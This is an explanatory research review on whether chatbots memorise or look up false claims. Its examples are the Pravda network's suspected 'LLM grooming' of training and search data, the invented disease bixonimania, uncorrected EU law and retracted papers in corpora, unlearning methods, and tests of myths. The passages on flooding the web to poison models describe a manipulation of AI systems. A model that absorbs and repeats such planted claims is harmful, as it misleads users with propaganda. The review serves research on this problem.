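### Carrying the question over to pretraining

To find out whether a reputable source outweighs many poor ones during training, researchers would have to control both how reliable each source has been and how many documents support each side. They could invent several dozen publications and mix their articles into an ordinary corpus. Half of the publications would usually agree with other documents on the same subjects, and half would often contradict them. Within each half, some publications would appear frequently and others rarely, so that researchers could separate the effect of reliability from that of frequency.

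The corpus would also need articles about some 200 invented remedies. For each remedy, reliable publications would make one claim and unreliable publications the opposite, in ratios from one-to-one to one-to-fifty. The articles should use different wording, since developers remove exact copies, and should appear throughout training so that neither side benefits from coming last. With 500 articles of 500 tokens for each remedy, the articles would total 50 million tokens. That is about 0.03% of the 160 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their 1.6-billion-parameter models, so the experiment is feasible for a well-funded research group.

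After pretraining, the researchers would ask about each remedy without naming any publication, and measure the probability of each claim. A simple way to express the result is to suppose that one article from a reliable publication counts for as much as w articles from unreliable ones. With R reliable articles and U unreliable ones, the probability of the reliable claim would be

wR / (wR + U).

Let w be the weight a model gives one reliable article relative to one unreliable article. If only repetition matters, w is 1, and with 10 reliable articles and 40 unreliable ones, the reliable claim would have a probability of 20%. The two claims would be equally probable if w were 4, and the reliable claim would have a probability of 67% if w were 8. Testing a range of article mixes would show whether w changes with the ratio or the total number of articles.

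The researchers should train a second model on the same corpus with the names of the reliable and unreliable publications swapped. If the preference follows each publication's record rather than its name, it should reverse. They should also repeat the questions after post-training, which might change how the model answers without changing what it learned.

The same experiment could test how much prompt studies reveal about pretraining. A third model would be trained on the publications' records but not on the articles about the remedies, which researchers would put in its prompt instead. If its answers agreed with the reliable publications at about the same ratios as the first model's, inexpensive prompt tests would be a reasonable guide to what models learn from a corpus. If its answers agreed with them far more often, those tests would overstate how much influence a reputable source has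 against many poor ones in training.

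## Are false answers memorised or looked up?

When a chatbot repeats a fringe claim, people outside the company usually cannot tell whether the model learned it in training or fetched it from a web page. If the claim was fetched, the company can drop the website from its search results, but a learned claim stays in the parameters until the company retrains or edits the model. A fetched answer is also poor evidence for any of the four views because it reveals little about what the model learned from its training data.

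### The same question with search on and off

Researchers can test whether a model memorised a false answer or looked it up by asking the same question many times each with web search on and off. They should also compare the date of the claim with the model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. If nobody had published the claim before the cutoff, the model cannot have learned it in training.

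A false answer with search off does not prove that the model learned the claim, because the question itself may suggest the answer. A model that has never encountered the herb might still agree that it cures bladder infections. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by asking about a similar claim that they have invented and never published. Suppose a chatbot agrees with the herb claim in 40% of its answers with search on and 12% with search off, and agrees with the invented claim in 10% of its answers with search off. Then, roughly,

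fetched: 40 − 12 = 28 percentage points

learned: 12 − 10 = 2 percentage points

and the other 10 points are guesses. The split is only rough, because search can also correct something that a model learned wrongly, and because developers' stated cutoffs are approximate.

Auditors rarely distinguish false answers that a chatbot memorised from those it looked up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), for example, let each chatbot decide whether to search, because they assumed that most users keep the default settings (*Additional methodological details appendix*). This is a sensible way to find out what users see, but it mixes memorised and looked-up answers. Most of the evidence therefore comes from audits of chatbots that can search, or from separate tests of models that cannot.

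### Claims from the Pravda network

The best-known dispute over whether false answers are memorised or looked up concerns the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimates that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them, and one of the English sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit suspects that the network is targeting AI systems, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

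NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots for *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts wrote three prompts for each of 15 false claims that the Moscow-based network had spread. One prompt asked about the claim neutrally, another assumed it was true, and a third tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 151 of 450 answers (33.6%), debunked it in 217 and gave no real answer in 82.

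Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's false stories, and some of those answers debunked the claim. At least 95 of the 151 false answers therefore had no such link. Some of these may lack a link because two of the chatbots never cite sources, but others could have come from different websites, from training or from the wording of the prompt.

In at least one case, the chatbot must have looked up its false answer. When NewsGuard asked whether Ukraine's Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, one chatbot cited a Pravda article from 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its results in March, too soon for a developer to have trained a model on that article and released it. Other claims in the test may date back as far as 2022, so a model could have memorised those.

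*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a similar audit with a much lower rate of false answers. On 22 April 2025, the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three concerned famous claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

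| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Yes-or-no questions, with a request for sources |
| What counts as a false answer | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat | Confirms the claim |
| False answers | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers that link to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The two audits differ less in how often chatbots linked to the network than in how often they gave false answers. In the smaller audit, none of the 96 answers about the three famous claims cited the network. Excluding those answers raises the share with links to 10.6%, close to NewsGuard's 12.4%. The chatbots seem to have found the network's pages about equally often in both audits, but to have accepted the claims far more often in NewsGuard's.

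The prompts probably explain much of that difference. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were malicious, so a chatbot that obeyed all of those and handled the rest perfectly would still have scored 33%. But four of the ten chatbots repeated the effigy story even after a neutral question. NewsGuard also asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network, and six chatbots accepted that premise. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it.

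Scoring probably matters less. The researchers object that NewsGuard counted answers as false even when they flagged a claim as disinformation. Under NewsGuard's published rules, an answer that calls the claim misinformation counts as a debunk, while one that repeats it with only a warning counts as false. In a 2024 NewsGuard audit, according to an extract republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, chatbots repeated false claims outright in 152 of 570 answers and with a disclaimer in another 29. Leaving out those 29 would have lowered the rate from 31.8% to 26.7%. A similar change in 2025 would remove only a small part of the gap between 33.6% and 5%.

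The choice of chatbots and the timing could also have contributed. By April, NewsGuard's findings had received wide coverage, so there was more debunking online and companies may have begun to block the network. NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its results for each chatbot, which makes these explanations hard to check.

### Grooming or a lack of good text

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda references better than grooming does. All 34 references came from narrow questions, and the researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced them on every kind of question. That does not follow, because a claim's probability in the cross-entropy calculation depends on its share of the text on the same question. Flooding the web should therefore work best where little other text exists, so learned and fetched claims would both be most common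 in data voids.

The links are better evidence that the chatbots looked pages up, because the researchers found no invented web addresses. But Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 links, and Gemini, which gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, never cited the network. Gemini may have relied on other pages, learned the claims in training or guessed. Its answers to a repeated question differed 17% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the other chatbots, so it may often have been uncertain.

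The researchers doubt that the chatbots were making things up, because several of them supported the same false claims. This agreement is weak evidence, because models often make the same wrong guesses, as they did in the experiment on concepts that do not exist. Models that get a yes-or-no question wrong also necessarily give the same answer.

NewsGuard acknowledges that data voids matter. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, describes chatbots as reliable on well-covered events. Nearly all of them identified the Bucha massacre as a Russian atrocity. They did worse on "Jepp Hansen", an invented Danish pilot whom Russian media reported killed in Ukraine. Before that story, online mentions of the name were mainly about an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant.

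Sadeghi responds to the emphasis on voids by arguing that propagandists fill them on purpose. By May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the claims, citing other Russian propaganda sites instead, so blocking one network did not remove the falsehoods from search. Alyukov and colleagues answer that the network copies pro-Kremlin material of every kind, whereas a campaign aimed at voids would concentrate on obscure topics. But a network that copies everything will fill some voids whether or not anyone planned it, so both explanations can be true of the same answer.

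The lower figure may understate the problem, because all the questions in that audit were in English. Sadeghi reports that the Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite the network in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it offers AI companies a product for blocking such claims.

The network's text could still reach models through training. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab, a group that investigates disinformation, found that Wikipedia pages linked to the network's sites as sources. Once a claim enters a Wikipedia article, it appears on a more reputable site, and a filter that blocks the original sites would not catch it. Neither audit measured whether any model had learned a claim this way.

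### Bixonimania

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts, the first on 16 March, and two preprints, on 26 April and 6 May. The preprints looked like research papers but were full of jokes. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper included the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

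Chatbots soon described the invented disease, bixonimania, as real. *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, an article in Smithsonian magazine, gives examples from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light causes it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match the disease. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others described only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

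The name then entered the medical literature. In November 2024, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 people with dark circles around their eyes. They called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and said research on its mechanism was underway. The journal, Cureus, retracted the article on 30 March 2026. Its *Retraction* notice (2026) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree with the decision.

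*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses the case as an example of false scientific claims that models have internalised. The timeline better fits the answers being looked up, at least for the earliest ones. In April 2024, the first blog post was at most six weeks old, which left almost no time to crawl it, train a model on it and release that model. A handful of documents would also be unusually few to teach a model a new disease.

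Later answers could have been either memorised or looked up. According to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might still have suggested bixonimania in 2025, when newer models could have trained on the blog posts, the preprints and the Cureus article. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, an interview with Scientific American, Osmanovic Thunström credits Common Crawl but also says that chatbots take in live information from the internet. She recalls describing pink eyelids to a chatbot, which first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. Neither account compares these answers with answers given with search turned off.

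Such a comparison is harder to run on current chatbots. The disease has its own Wikipedia page, and several chatbots corrected their answers after the Nature report, so a search now brings up the hoax. Researchers could still compare two older open models without search, one with training text ending before March 2024 and the other with text ending in 2025. If only the newer model named bixonimania when given the symptoms, it would almost certainly have learned the name in training.

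### Official texts and their corrections

Models clearly can memorise text that a state has spread, since commercial models completed distinctive phrases from Chinese state media. It is harder to show that they have memorised an error and give it as an answer. Gracia (*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, 2026) approached this using texts with a known wrong version and a known correction. The European Union publishes corrections to its laws, the editors of internet standards list verified errors, and journals retract papers. For example, the first French version of one EU directive required companies to keep certain records for at least one year, and the correction changed this to two years.

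Training data often include the original text without the correction. In EurlexResources, a collection of EU legal texts, Gracia found the wrong version of 1,989 of the 2,082 passages that the search could test (95.5%). In a random sample of 100, 46 errors affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the rule. Excluding scope, the most debatable category, the number falls to 20. At least 124 of 1,764 mistakes in EU law had also spread to ordinary web pages in FineWeb-2, mostly on sites outside the EU's own.

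Gracia searched peS2o, a corpus of academic papers, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200, roughly a third. Among health and biology papers, the share was 48%. In a sample of 145 papers, 115 (79%) had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus. The matching method failed a first check, with 25 of 30 matches correct, but a larger check confirmed 145 of 150.

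A retracted paper can still report accurate findings, for example if it was retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication. The notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% of the matched papers, a paper mill or rigged peer review for 22%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. The 12,200 papers are therefore a loose upper bound on false science from this source.

Gracia then wrote 59 questions on which the original and corrected texts give different answers, and put them to five models that had no access to search or documents. The models gave neither version in 168 of the 295 answers. They gave the wrong version in 57 of the other 127, or 45%. The uncertainty range, 31% to 60%, includes the 50% expected from choosing between the versions at random. Only one of the 295 answers included an admission of not knowing.

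To find out whether the models could recognise the right version, Gracia showed them both passages, in each order:

| What the models received | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 55% of answers that gave either version |
| Both passages | 53.4% |
| Both passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| Both passages, with dates and the correction labelled | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose by position, picking the second passage 82% to 95% of the time. With labels, they chose the correction in 99% to 100% of cases, while the smallest model chose it in 65%. The larger models could use the information in the labels, but lacked it when the passages were unlabelled. However, these labels were in the prompt, and warnings attached to training documents had little effect in *Believe It or Not*.

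Some of the closed-book answers may reflect shared knowledge. On three questions, including one about safety tests for plastics that touch food, all five models gave the wrong version. On six others, all five gave the corrected one. If the models had answered independently at their average rates, the expected counts would be about 0.02 and 0.04 questions. Shared training text could explain the agreement, but so could wording that makes one answer sound more natural.

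After a more direct test, the study still had no evidence that errors in the training data caused the errors in the answers. Gracia compared a general model with a legal model built from it and trained on a large legal corpus that includes EurlexResources. If the legal model had absorbed the errors, it should have preferred the wrong passages more often than the general model did. It preferred them in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs, compared with 54.6% for the general model. Both were an older kind of model that fills in missing words, so the result may not apply to chatbots.

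The study also relies heavily on one AI model, Anthropic's Claude, which read the passages, rated their seriousness, wrote the questions and judged the answers. A law student reviewed the published examples and six of the answers, but no person checked the remaining cases. Gracia is unusually candid in reporting six failed controls and several failed predictions, but also co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool. The counts of uncorrected text are easier to trust than the answer rates, because anyone can search the same public datasets.

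### Do models know what journals have retracted?

Publicity about a retraction might make up for a missing notice, since news stories and blog posts also enter training data. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested this with 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. All were retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' cutoffs. Thelwall gave each paper's title and abstract to three open models without search and asked them whether the paper had been retracted.

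GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 identified 19 (12%). Fourteen papers were common to all three sets, compared with an expected 0.5 if the models' answers were unrelated. False claims of retraction were also rare, at about 0.1% of usable answers on a large comparison set. The models had evidently learned something about a few retractions, though the reasons in their answers were often wrong.

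The prompt may have failed to elicit some of what the models had learned. In many wrong answers, the models cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the title and abstract, as if the question were about that text. Asking them to recall news about the paper might work better. Even so, a reader who asks an offline model to summarise a retracted finding gives it less of a cue about retractions than Thelwall did.

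### Removing a learned claim

If a model has learned a retracted claim, a developer may try unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge. One common method, gradient difference, minimises

average log p(answer) on questions to forget + λ × average [−log p(answer)] on questions to keep.

Minimising the first term makes the unwanted answers less probable. The second term is the ordinary training loss, which protects other knowledge, and λ sets how strong that protection is.

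Paul and colleagues tested whether this removes the claim or only the answers to particular questions. They took 141 claims from 91 retracted papers, wrote questions about them in several formats and split the questions into two sets. They trained each model to forget the answers in the first set, then tested it on the second, which covered the same claims. The table also includes negative preference optimisation, a method that treats the unwanted answers as bad examples, with an added term to protect other knowledge. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad exam.

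| Model | Questions it trained to forget | Other questions on the same claims | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 before unlearning | 87.9% | 84.6% | 58.8% |
| Olmo 3 after gradient difference | 44.6% | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 before unlearning | 84.6% | 76.2% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3 after gradient difference | 67.9% | 75.4% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 after negative preference optimisation | 33.1% | 12.8% | 51.1% |

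Gradient difference suppressed the answers to the practised questions but left most of the others intact. The stronger method removed both, but it also lowered Llama's exam score by almost 14 points. When Paul and colleagues reversed the two sets, Olmo's forgetting spread to the questions it had not practised, where its score fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. Its score on questions about related papers, which it was supposed to remember, also fell from 87.3% to 68.3%.

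The high starting scores don't show that Olmo had memorised nearly nine in ten retracted claims, because the researchers used its answers to select questions it could already get right. Many were also true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess. The experiment is better evidence about removing claims than about how much models learn. If a model did learn the herb claim from a corpus, unlearning might stop it from answering "yes" to one question but leave it recommending the herb in reply to another.

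### Famous falsehoods

Models do much better on famous errors than on obscure ones, although early chatbots such as Alpaca often repeated the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four newer models on 50 popular myths, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains. With neutral wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. In two sets of human answers, the figures were 51% and 63%.

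The correct answer to all 50 was "false", so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Some of the statements are also debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatise people. The gap between models and people is wide enough that these problems probably do not explain all of it, but they make the exact rates less meaningful.

Koopman and Zuccon also approximated a test with search on and off by repeating the questions with one retrieved web passage in the prompt. The share of myths endorsed fell from 8% to zero for Llama 4 but rose from 8% to 10%, one extra myth, for Gemini. The models endorsed few of the myths even without the passage, so they must have learned to reject most of them in training.

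The models had learned the myths as well. When the researchers asked for a passage supporting each myth and put it into the prompt, Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths, Gemini 51%, GPT-4o 41% and Llama 4 only 4%. A model can therefore store both a myth and its refutation, but be more likely to give the refutation when asked directly.

Results for conspiracy beliefs are less reassuring. *Do Androids Dream of Unseen Puppeteers?* (Corso, Pierri and De Francisci Morales, 2025) tested four open models on survey statements that psychologists use to measure a conspiratorial outlook. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, average agreement was 3.8 for statements that the truth is hidden from the public, 3.4 for statements that nothing happens by coincidence, and 2.2 for statements about UFOs and aliens.

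The survey suggests that models reject specific, well-known conspiracy theories more firmly than the broader outlook behind them. It does not show that they accept false conspiracy theories, because agreeing with a general statement is not necessarily a mistake. Governments do keep some things secret, and people also agree moderately with the statements about hidden truth.

### Does debunking explain the difference?

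Models may handle famous myths better than obscure ones because debunking text and post-training rarely cover obscure claims. Corso and colleagues similarly suggest that training concentrates on specific beliefs because a general outlook is harder to target. Koopman and Zuccon also consider whether the models were trained on more text against the myths than for them, but they could not check this without the training data.

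The obscure cases are consistent with the idea that debunking text helps models reject false claims. The corrections in Gracia's study were mostly absent from the legal dataset, few people discuss them elsewhere, and the models did about as well as chance. When models used search, questions about famous Russian claims produced no Pravda references. But famous and obscure claims also differ in other ways. Many famous myths are less plausible than a one-word error in a regulation, and models resist implausible claims even without debunking text.

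The conspiracy survey provides a little evidence that post-training plays a role. It included a version of Gemma 3 altered to remove its safeguards, which agreed with the conspiratorial statements more than the ordinary version did. Some of the ordinary model's scepticism may therefore come from the safeguards rather than from pretraining. But the alteration could also have made the model more agreeable in general, so comparing the same model before and after post-training would provide better evidence.

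The retracted papers in Thelwall's study are the hardest case for this explanation. They were among the most widely discussed retractions, yet the models missed more than 80% of them. The papers may have drawn more attention when they first appeared than when the journals withdrew them, so text that treated the findings as sound could still have outnumbered the corrections. If so, a model's protection against a false claim depends on the proportion of corrections in the text about it, not on how famous the claim is.
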